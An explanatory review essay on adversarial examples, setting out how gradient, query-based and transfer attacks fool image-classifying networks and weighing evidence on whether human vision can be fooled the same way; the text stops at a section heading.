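# Why human perception is hard to attack by optimization: gradients, queries, noise and memory

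## What attackers of networks have and attackers of people lack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, after searching for a change that makes a system give a wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples concerns photographs and neural networks, programs that learn to name the object in a picture from many labelled pictures. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a school bus may label it an ostrich after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for anyone to notice. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, knew of no picture that fools a person in this way.

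The searches that defeat networks use either the network's internals or many thousands of easily obtained answers from a target that doesn't fatigue, and nobody can get either from a person. Human vision may also be sturdier, but how strongly people's record of resisting attack supports that conclusion depends on how much the searches need this access.

### The definition, and how to measure a small change

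Write $f$ for the system, $x$ for an image and $l$ for its correct label, and suppose $f(x)=l$, so that the system starts out right. By the standard definition, which Wichmann and Geirhos carry over to people unchanged, $x+\delta$ is an untargeted adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq l \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses a wrong label $t$ beforehand and gets that label, $f(x+\delta)=t$, with a change $\delta$ no larger than $\epsilon$. This limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change.

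Here, an adversarial change does not have to be invisible, and the answer it produces does not have to differ from a human one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) insist on both points in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, because either requirement would make adversarial examples for people impossible by definition. A change that alters what someone sees, for instance, is not imperceptible to that person. They count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the clean image, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class.

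Two measures of size matter most. Treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number; the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for networks, has three numbers per pixel and so $n = 150{,}528$ in all. Turning it from solid black to solid white changes every number by 1, which gives the largest possible L2 change, $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$. In general

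$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

so an L∞ budget of 0.01 permits an L2 change of at most about 3.9. The converse fails badly. An attacker with an L2 budget of 3.9 could spend all of it on flipping fifteen numbers from 0 to 1, and an L∞ budget of 0.01 forbids that outright.

At an L∞ budget of 0.01, Wichmann and Geirhos got an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used network, to label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, whichever they chose. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations change their answers less. The training budget was 4/255, or about 0.016, which is at most 6.1 in L2. Elsayed and colleagues, who wanted to affect people, used 32/255 in one condition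 and 40/255 in another. On a 224×224 image, even the smaller of these budgets would allow an L2 change of about 49, and the perturbation is plainly visible.

### How the search works when the attacker can see everything

The workhorse is projected gradient descent. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label $y$, and it needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the image: for each of the 150,528 numbers, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little. The attack goes like this:

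1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull back any number that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value (this is the projection), and keep all of them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then try again from other random starts.

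Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write steps 2 to 4, for network parameters $\theta$ and the set $S$ of allowed perturbations, as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

A targeted attack uses the same loop but lowers the loss for the label $t$. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

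Such a search mostly avoids getting stuck, even though the loss is a very uneven function of the image. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. For each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The method has barely changed since. *FlyHack* (2026), an attack on a model of the fly's visual system, used a random start and 60 steps of $\epsilon/10$. In a pilot, the loss had levelled off within 20 steps. Its controls included random noise of the same amplitude, which tests whether the direction of the change matters or just the amount.

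A single backward pass through the network gives an attacker the whole gradient, which is all 150,528 slopes. An attacker without the gradient could change each input number slightly and watch the output, but would need 150,528 extra queries (a query is one input shown to the target and one answer received) to take one step.

### The ladder of access

Attackers often have less than this. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by how much access they require, and white-box attacks require the most. In these, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute gradients. In score-based attacks, the attacker sees only the probabilities that the network assigns to each label and estimates the gradient from how they change. In hard-label attacks, the attacker sees only the final answer to each query. Hard-label attacks can find perturbations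 about as small as those found by gradient attacks, if the attacker can make enough queries and already has one image, however heavily altered, that gets the wrong answer he wants.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker gets no answers from the target while he searches. In a transfer attack, he trains or borrows a surrogate, a model he can differentiate, and attacks that in the hope that the result also works on the target. Ranking this attack lowest is slightly misleading, because Brendel and colleagues point out that a good surrogate requires knowledge of the target's training data, which a hard-label attack doesn't need.

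*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that a network able to withstand every white-box attack will also withstand attackers who know less. Surviving weaker kinds of attacker gives no assurance about stronger ones, and people have only ever faced the weaker kinds.

### What a query to a person looks like

Psychophysicists study how judgements depend on measurable properties of a stimulus, and their standard unit of questioning is the trial. In the experiment of Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen. In each trial, a cross appeared for half a second to a second to fix the participant's gaze. An image followed for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, limit how long the visual system can process the image. The participant then had a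 little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each trial took between three and four seconds, and each participant did between 140 and 950 trials.

This is a forced choice: the participant has to pick one of the labels on offer, even when unsure. Someone who saw nothing would still be right half the time with two labels, and one time in sixteen with sixteen. That is the chance level. There is also a ceiling, because people blink, drift off and hit the wrong button. The fraction of trials on which this happens, and the answer has nothing to do with the image, is the lapse rate $\lambda$. If an attentive observer picks label A for image $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and a lapsing one picks either label at random, then

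$$P(\text{A}\mid x)=(1-\lambda)\,p(x)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

*Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (Bak and Pillow, 2018) models observers this way for any number of choices. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes a lapse rate of 2%, which caps accuracy at 99% no matter how clear the image is.

Even a one percent error rate matters, because an attacker is looking for rare errors. An observer with that rate who sees a thousand perturbed images, once each, will get about ten wrong even if none of the perturbations had any effect.

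The formal definition treats $f$ as a function, but a person may give different answers to the same image, so the natural substitute is a probability. A successful perturbation could then be one that makes the wrong label the usual answer, or one that merely makes it more frequent than before. The second requirement is much easier to meet, and the two are easy to confuse. Wichmann and Geirhos use the stricter requirement. Their "crocodile conjecture" holds that no perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.01 will make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile. To refute it, they ask for a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", with the image at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. They consider 63-millisecond presentations a different matter, because people then err on about a quarter of the clean images.

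### Network and person side by side

Wichmann and Geirhos write that the usual attack methods do not apply to human perception because it is "stochastic, sequence dependent" and provides no gradients. The comparison below details these obstacles and adds some more mundane ones.

| | Network on the attacker's own computer | Person in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Exact, for every number in the image | None |
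| Form of answer | A probability for every label | One button press |
| Price of a query | Milliseconds of computing | Seconds of paid time |
| Repeatability | Same image, same answer | Same image, sometimes another answer |
| Memory between queries | None | Recent images and answers sway the next one |
| Change over time | None, unless someone retrains it | Learning, fatigue, wandering attention |

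A button press can convey slightly more than a bare label. Reznik and colleagues gave their participants six buttons, three for each of two labels, marked "certain", "hesitating" and "guessing". This crude score raises the most that a trial can reveal from one bit to about 2.6, which is still very little compared with a thousand probabilities.

Participants in their study did 203 trials in about 20 minutes at $12 an hour, so each trial took about six seconds and cost about two cents in wages. Only 168 of the trials showed a new test image; five were attention checks, and thirty were repeats to test whether participants answered consistently. The experimenters discarded 4 of their 64 participants for careless answers. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single image from 100,000 starting points. Testing just those starting points on people, with one trial each and no optimization steps, would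 take nearly five hundred such sessions.

The last three rows are about whether answers to different queries can be compared. A network gives an image the same answer on the ten-thousandth query as it would have on the first. A person's answer can change because of internal noise (variability inside the observer) and because of history. *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions* (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014) lists adaptation, learning, attention, motivation and previous stimuli and responses among the things besides the stimulus that can influence a decision. Some of these pull an answer towards or away from the last few trials (the pull of recent stimuli on present perception is called serial dependence), and others change the observer slowly over a session. Experimenters usually guard against these effects by shuffling the order of trials, as Reznik and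 colleagues did. An attacker searching step by step can't fully do this, because each image he shows depends on the answer to the one before.

Some rows are more serious obstacles than others. An attacker without gradients or scores, the first two rows, can make up for them by asking more questions. Brendel and colleagues used neither when they ran a hard-label attack on two commercial image-recognition services from a company called Clarifai. But the other four rows make it hard to ask a person many questions and to combine the answers, so the main obstacle seems to be the combination of rows.

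### Why a failed attack proves little

One working adversarial example is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, though with a person it has to work often enough to rule out lapses. Showing that a system is robust is harder, because the claim covers every image within the budget and no experiment tests them all. "Adversarial robustness is a negative goal", as Carlini and colleagues put it. They point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching it. Wichmann and Geirhos make a parallel point about whether networks can learn a given task, where one success shows that they can but one failure has "limited implications".

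The history of defences for networks supports this. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that attackers evaded all ten detection methods in one early study, circumvented seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and later broke all thirteen in another batch. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before the network classifies it. Accuracy was 78.73% with no attack and 78.84% under white-box projected gradient descent. When the attacker took gradients from a surrogate for the compression stage, accuracy fell to 0.98%. The defence had made the gradient useless for finding adversarial images, but those images still existed.

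An attack can fail because the target is robust or because the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced a test to distinguish the two. The test keeps the network's inner layers and replaces the final one with a two-way classifier, trained to separate points well inside the perturbation budget around an image from points on the budget's edge. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists. The original attack is then run on the modified network. If it doesn't find an adversarial example there, its earlier failure is not evidence that the original network is robust. Of thirteen published evaluations, eleven failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

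A failed attack is some evidence that the target is robust if the attack was strong, tailored to that target, and had passed a check like this. Attacks on people can't be checked this way, because nobody can plant a known weakness in a person's visual system and see whether the experiment finds it. Reznik and colleagues, crediting the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, also leave open the possibility that each observer has their own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because it is so hard to aim a search at one individual.

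## Two explanations of why people are hard to fool

Nobody has found a tiny change to a clear photograph that makes people misread it, and there are two main explanations. The access explanation is that such changes exist, but attackers can't find them because they can't search a person the way they search a network. The representation explanation is that human vision encodes images in a way that prevents small changes from making people misread them, so even an attacker with perfect access would fail.

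Both sides accept that nobody can get gradients from a person. Wichmann and Geirhos, who argue firmly for human robustness, also concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether people have adversarial examples. The two sides disagree about what to believe until that is known.

### The argument from access

Elsayed and colleagues observe that many attack algorithms need a model's architecture and parameters. Nobody has the equivalent for a brain, so these algorithms do not seem usable against people. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about monkeys. Without a detailed model of the visual system, an experimenter has to try perturbations in random directions. Images have so many dimensions that these are unlikely to come close to the worst direction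 in the time an experiment allows. Guo and colleagues did find that neurons late in the visual pathway respond to changes as small as the ones that fool networks. They add that researchers, themselves included, had thought this unlikely, which had left a gap in what was known.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers reliably find small adversarial perturbations only if they have the target's gradients, a very large number of comparable answers from it, or a surrogate that closely resembles it.
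2. Nobody has had any of these for a person.
3. A system can resist attackers who lack all three and still have adversarial examples close to almost every image.
4. Therefore, people's record of resisting attack does not settle whether they have adversarial examples.

The third premise comes from experience with networks. For example, the image-compressing defence made gradients useless but did not eliminate the adversarial images. *Bio-inspired Robustness* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2021) calls this "gradient masking" and notes that randomness inside a network can cause it. A person's inconsistent answers might hide weaknesses in the same way.

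The conclusion is only that human robustness is untested, which could be true even if people were perfectly robust. The access explanation itself is a stronger claim, that adversarial examples for people exist. Its strong form is that people are as fragile as ordinary networks, which requires the further premise that human vision shares whatever makes those networks fragile.

Elsayed and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues, raise something close to the strong form, but only as a possibility. Elsayed and colleagues found that their perturbations swayed people who saw an image briefly but generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. They suggest that people with unlimited time may be more robust because of the brain's lateral and top-down connections, or may still be highly vulnerable, but to different perturbations, because the networks used as surrogates lack those connections. Guo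 and colleagues also allow that primate object recognition may not be robust at all.

Their own recordings count against the strong form, though, because the neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50 and about as sensitive as those of robust networks. The recordings better fit a moderate version, in which people are about as fragile as a robust network. People would still have adversarial examples under this version, because robust networks have them too.

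To find out, Guo and colleagues propose "iterative adversarial psychophysics". In their work on monkeys, they fitted a model to recorded responses, used the model's gradients to design perturbations, showed these to the monkey, and refitted the model to the new responses before designing the next batch. In a human version, the person's answers would replace the recordings. The experimenter would never obtain the person's own gradient, but the surrogate model should match that person more closely with each round. Of the three kinds of access in the first premise, a close surrogate seems the easiest to obtain.

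### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos expect such a search to fail. Their crocodile conjecture is that no perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.01 will make people see bananas as a crocodile. On an ordinary display, which has 256 brightness levels for each colour, this budget lets an attacker change each number by at most two levels. The bananas and the crocodile are examples of a more general conjecture, that nobody can make a person see any image as anything they choose, as an attacker can with an ordinary network.

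Wichmann and Geirhos propose a test in which people look directly at an image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and make a forced choice about what it shows. Under these conditions, people would almost never get the clean image wrong. Wichmann and Geirhos also don't accept experiments that use only related pairs, such as cats and dogs. Shifting someone's answer from "cat" to "dog" on a barely visible image is a much smaller effect than making them see a banana as a crocodile.

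For similar reasons, they refuse to call three other sorts of image adversarial:

- Hard images are unmodified pictures that happen to be difficult. A popular collection of these has the name "Natural Adversarial Examples", which they consider a mistake.
- Ambiguous images support more than one reading, like the well-known drawing of a rabbit that is also a duck.
- Visual illusions, such as the Kanizsa triangle (a triangle that people see although nobody has drawn its sides), depend on a particular arrangement of shapes.

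All of these effects belong to special pictures, whereas attacks on networks work on arbitrary ones.

This restriction is sensible because any observer who sorts images into cats and dogs will find some borderline, and a minute change can tip a borderline image either way. If that counted, everything that classifies images would have adversarial examples. But the restriction also makes the conjecture easier to defend. Suppose that small perturbations could make people misread one clear photograph in fifty. The general conjecture would survive, even though an attacker could exploit this weakness.

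Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people are hard to fool because they rely heavily on shape to recognize objects, and a tiny perturbation cannot significantly change an object's shape or boundaries. Much of the evidence comes from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People who saw these images for 200 milliseconds identified the objects almost exclusively by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a texture bias of between 57.1% and 82.8%, depending on their design. In a 2021 comparison of 52 networks, some newer ones relied more on shape, but even these still relied more on texture than people did.

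This is good evidence that people go by shape, but it does not show that they are robust. A change of two brightness levels cannot move the outline of a banana in a photograph, but a visual system has to work out that outline from the light it receives, and a small, well-designed change might disrupt the computation. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that some of their much larger perturbations disrupted the edges of objects or created new texture boundaries. The shape argument works only if human edge-finding is hard to disrupt, which is one of the points the two sides disagree about.

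The safeguard could also come later. Guo and colleagues suggest an unknown error-correction mechanism, either across the whole population of neurons they sampled or in a brain area that reads from it. Individual neurons could then be sensitive while the person's answer stayed right. The top-down connections that Elsayed and colleagues mention are another candidate. But Wichmann and Geirhos point out that any recurrent network (one with feedback loops) that runs for a finite time has an equivalent feedforward network. If feedback protects people, a deep enough feedforward network could in principle have the same protection.

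### Can people see what networks see?

The second premise of the access argument is that nobody has a close surrogate for a person. That premise is doubtful if people and networks rely on the same features, and failed transfer attacks are then real evidence that people are robust. If they rely on different features, transfer attacks are a poor test of that robustness.

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, looked for features shared by people and networks in eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. Most of the experiments asked participants to guess the label a network had given to an image it labelled strangely. Many of the images were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. These don't meet the formal definition of an adversarial example because they have no correctly labelled original. Other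 experiments used altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with misleading textures.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average share of images on which people and network agreed. The two measures give very different impressions:

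| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, guess the network's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
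| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The gap is widest with 48 labels. Someone who guesses at random on 48 images will match the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. If $k$ is the number of matches, blindfolded participants would score

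$$P(k\ge 2)+\tfrac12 P(k=1)\approx 0.26+0.19=0.45 .$$

A score of 88% is well above 45%, but it is possible even if each person matches the network on very few images. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on as many as half the images. In one of those experiments, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. One image that the network labelled a chain-link fence does look like a chain-link fence.

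Firestone defended the original measure in his published review of the reanalysis for the journal *eLife*. The creators of the fooling images had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and he argued that this is false if nearly everyone beats chance, even by a small margin. He is right, and the average agreement supports the same conclusion. But an attacker who wants a surrogate needs to know how large the agreement is, and most of these figures are modest.

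Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, participants saw ten fooling patterns with four labels each, one of which was the network's. When the other three were random, 100 people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. Another 100 people saw alternatives that suited the pattern's appearance, and they agreed with the network only 28.5% of the time. A glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People seem to have used colour or curvature to rule out options, while the network was over 99% confident with a thousand labels to choose from.

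The second experiment compared different patterns for the same label. A separate group had picked the patterns most and least like the labelled object. The network was equally confident about both, but people scored well above chance on the most similar patterns and below chance on the least similar. In the third experiment, agreement was 26% on patterns made to fool ImageNet networks, where chance was 10%, and near chance on patterns made to fool digit-reading networks. For the fourth, the researchers generated new static-like images, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

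The fifth experiment is the most relevant to transfer attacks, because attackers often try to fool several networks at once in the hope of fooling another. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 patterns that ten networks labelled alike with high confidence. When the networks' label was offered alongside well-chosen alternatives, people picked it slightly less often than chance. They agreed more with one another, so their answers weren't just random. An attack that transfers well between networks may therefore transfer badly to people.

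Zhou and Firestone explain some failures differently. People may miss certain perturbations because of the limits of their eyes, regardless of how they later recognize objects. In a famous example where a classifier mislabels a panda as a gibbon, the change is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. This would be real robustness, since a change that the eye filters out can't fool anyone, but it wouldn't be evidence about how people encode objects.

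Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason. The same algorithm produced some patterns that people could decipher and others that they couldn't, and some attacks use changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. A change that people don't notice may also still affect the brain. Guo and colleagues asked people whether two briefly shown images were identical. At an L2 budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet monkey neurons responded to perturbations of that size.

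People and current networks seem to rely on rather different features. This gives the representation explanation only limited support, because a different representation need not be safer. Dujmović and colleagues note that some adversarial images fail to transfer even between networks. A network that isn't fooled by another network's adversarial images may still be fooled by images designed to attack it.

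The same problem affects a thought experiment by Wichmann and Geirhos. They imagine a test set of adversarial images and slightly unusual viewpoints, on which people would do almost as well as usual and networks could score zero. But the images would come from a search for ones that fool networks. They add that one could also select distorted images that networks handle well and people don't. That makes the comparison fairer, but picking the worst images from an existing collection is a much weaker attack than searching for the worst possible change.

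### Changes that networks ignore

Some changes to an image have almost no effect on a network. A model metamer is an image that differs physically from another but produces practically the same activity in some layer of the network. If $g_k(x)$ is the activity that image $x$ produces in layer $k$, then $x'$ is a metamer of $x$ for that layer if

$$g_k(x')\approx g_k(x)\quad\text{although}\quad x'\neq x .$$

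An experimenter can make one with the attacker's own tool, the gradient, by adjusting an image until its activity matches.

Wichmann and Geirhos describe experiments of this kind by Feather and colleagues. People could recognize the objects in metamers for early layers, but metamers for later layers did not look alike to them. The later layers must therefore discard information that people use. Adversarial examples show that networks also respond to changes that people ignore.

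This is further evidence that the representations differ, and again it doesn't show which is safer. People have metamers too. Elsayed and colleagues mention earlier work that used a network-like model to make different images that people cannot tell apart when they view them briefly with a fixed gaze. A model can thus guide a successful search for changes that people overlook, though it may be much harder to find small changes that overturn their answers.

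### What better access would reveal

It helps to separate what attackers have achieved from what is possible. Let $\epsilon_{\text{found}}$ be the smallest budget at which anyone has made people usually misclassify clear images, $\epsilon_{\text{person}}$ the smallest budget at which this can be done at all, and $\epsilon_{\text{net}}$ the smallest budget that works on an ordinary network. Then

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{found}}}{\epsilon_{\text{net}}}=\frac{\epsilon_{\text{found}}}{\epsilon_{\text{person}}}\times\frac{\epsilon_{\text{person}}}{\epsilon_{\text{net}}} .$$

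The first factor on the right is how much poor access raises the budget an attacker needs, and the second is how much human vision raises it. If the strong access claim is true, the second factor is close to 1. If representation explains everything, the first factor is close to 1, and attackers have already done about as well as anyone could. Both factors could easily be well above 1. For instance, if poor access tripled the necessary budget and human vision raised it tenfold, people would appear thirty times as robust as an ordinary network.

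Each successful attack puts an upper limit on $\epsilon_{\text{person}}$, and a failed one doesn't change it. But success with a very large budget is uninformative. Guo and colleagues, citing work by Tramèr and others, note that with an L2 budget above 20 an attacker can paste in a picture of the target object. The interesting successes would be far below 20, near the crocodile conjecture's budget, which allows an L2 change of at most 3.9 on a standard image.

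If the access explanation is right, $\epsilon_{\text{found}}$ should keep falling as surrogates improve and experimenters collect more answers. The best perturbations might work only on the person whose answers shaped them and look like meaningless noise to everyone else. If the representation explanation is right, $\epsilon_{\text{found}}$ should stop falling early. Any perturbations that still worked would work by visibly changing the object, perhaps by giving the banana something like a crocodile's outline, and other people would see the change too.

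Varying the viewing time is another way to test the two explanations. If feedback in the brain corrects early mistakes, even perturbations tailored to one person should lose their effect when that person looks for longer. If feedback merely makes feedforward networks poor surrogates, a surrogate fitted to answers people give without time pressure should find perturbations that still work after a long look. The results may well be mixed, with $\epsilon_{\text{found}}$ falling for a while and then levelling off near the budgets that fool robust networks, in which case both explanations would be partly true.

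## Using networks as stand-ins to find images that fool people

A third position is that nobody can get a gradient from a person, but an attacker doesn't need one. If a network responds to image changes roughly as people do, the attacker can follow its gradient instead, and the resulting images should fool people too. Researchers have tried this on human observers several times since 2018. In the most successful experiment, people named the attacker's chosen object about 60% of the time. But the images were much further from their originals than the crocodile conjecture allows, and it is debatable whether they fooled people or just showed them something different.

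### What a borrowed gradient is worth

Let $g_p$ be a person's own unknown gradient, meaning how fast the evidence for some wrong answer rises in that person's visual system as each number in the image rises. Let $g_s$ be the surrogate's gradient for the same answer. If the attacker spends an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ in the surrogate's direction, then for small changes the person's evidence rises by about

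$$g_p\cdot \frac{\epsilon\, g_s}{\|g_s\|}=\epsilon\,\|g_p\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With the person's own gradient he would have gained $\epsilon\,\|g_p\|$, so using a surrogate multiplies the budget he needs by $1/\cos\theta$.

A random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.0026$ with any given gradient, so random noise would need nearly 400 times the ideal budget. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 would be a poor copy of the person by most standards, but it would need only ten times the ideal budget. This explains how a surrogate can work far better than noise but far worse than access to the person's own gradient. However, nobody has measured $\theta$ for a person, and the approximation breaks down for large changes.

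### Ten networks and a brief glimpse

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one, and Elsayed and colleagues tested whether it would also fool people. Their attack lowered a single loss, computed from the geometric mean of ten networks' probabilities. For trials in which the correct label was one of the options, they kept only the images that fooled all ten. They also put a "retinal layer" in front of each network to blur the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. Without this layer, the attack could have relied on fine detail near the edges that someone looking at the centre would never see.

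The experimenters first tested the images on two networks outside the ensemble, which gave the intended wrong label between 57% and 89% of the time. When they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, the same two networks changed their answers on at most about 1.5% of images. The flipped perturbations also served as the control in the tests on people, because they distort the image by the same amount but no longer line up with its contents.

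The participants sorted images into cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage, after seeing each one for about a fifteenth of a second. Some did more than one task, which makes 91 combinations of participant and task. Accuracy on adversarial images was lower than on clean images in 69 of the 91, and lower than on images with flipped perturbations in 61. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes an experiment with the same numbers of participants in each task, so the data are probably the same. It reports that the adversarial perturbations produced between 4 and 9 percentage points more errors than the flipped ones (95% confidence interval).

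Elsayed and colleagues included trials with no right answer, because extra errors could simply mean that the perturbation hid something useful. For example, someone sorting cats from dogs might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose "cat" or "dog". These images had to fool at least seven of the ten networks. In all three tasks, participants picked the attacker's label more often than chance. The effect was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

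Veerabadran and colleagues also ran the cat and dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. A little of the effect therefore remained when people could look for as long as they liked, although the researchers concede that the perturbations in this experiment may simply have covered informative parts of the image.

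### Smaller changes and unlimited time

A dog in a photograph is usually so easy to recognise that altering the image slightly towards "cat" rarely changes anyone's answer. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. Each pixel value in both versions was within 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels of the original, on a scale of 0 to 255.

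In the neatest of these experiments, participants saw two images of the same thing, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the image that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Someone who merely preferred the cleaner or the more distorted image would have picked the same one both times. The 389 participants instead tended to pick the image perturbed towards the class they were asked about. Averaged over the four budgets, they did so between 5 and 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance.

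Even at 2 levels, the effect was reliable. Participants chose the intended image 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in making the images. Inattention can't explain much of this gap, because even if participants had ignored the images on half of the trials, their rate on the other half would have been only 54%. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

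These results show that human vision has some slope in the direction the networks point. They do not show that anyone misread an image. If $s(x)$ is how cat-like an image looks to someone, the choice between two versions depends on

$$s(x+\delta_1)-s(x+\delta_2),$$

and whatever the original photograph contributes cancels out. To make that person call the omelette a cat, the perturbation would have to outweigh all the evidence for an omelette. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

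The choice of surrogate also mattered. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbouring regions, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. The two networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but people shown one image from each more often picked the self-attention network's image as looking like the target. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and its classifications depended somewhat more on shape. Similarity to human anatomy is therefore a poor guide to which surrogate will work, because the self-attention network is the less brain-like of the two.

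### Robust networks as guides

Ordinary networks respond to many patterns that people ignore, so much of their gradient is useless for fooling people. Adversarial training suppresses some of these responses, and the patterns a network still responds to may be closer to the ones people use. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with an ordinary ResNet-50 and three versions trained on adversarial examples with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

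Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. In each trial, an image appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it. A blank screen followed for another 200 milliseconds, and then nine buttons appeared in random positions, labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Participants had no time limit. Each session also included unperturbed photographs and trials with a plain circle or triangle. The researchers used the shape trials to estimate each participant's lapse rate and correct the results for lapses.

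Perturbations guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect. Those guided by the network trained at a budget of 3, with an L2 budget of 30 for the perturbation itself, stopped people from naming the original category in about 90% of answers. When the attack aimed at a particular category, about 60% of answers named that category, compared with 11% by chance.

The 60% rate at which participants chose the attacker's target is more impressive than the 90% disruption rate. A participant who could make out nothing and pressed one of the nine buttons at random would miss the original category 89% of the time, so a 90% disruption rate alone is what one would expect if the perturbation had destroyed the image. But that participant would choose the attacker's target only 11% of the time, so people must have seen something that resembled the target.

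The attack also worked on photographs from outside the networks' training set. Its success rate was 51% for new pictures of the same nine kinds of animal and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. It worked better for some targets than others, and Gaziv and colleagues conclude that many images are close to some other category, but not necessarily to every other category.

The advantage of using robust networks as guides may also explain some earlier failures. In experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, people were poor at deciphering fooling patterns that came from attacks on ordinary networks. Fooling ten such networks at once does little to help fool people if all ten share tendencies that people lack.

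Images shown for between 100 and 800 milliseconds disrupted perception about equally. If feedback in the brain had corrected early mistakes, the effect should have been weaker at longer durations. Perhaps there was no mistake to correct, because the images actually contained features of another animal.

### How much sturdier than a robust network?

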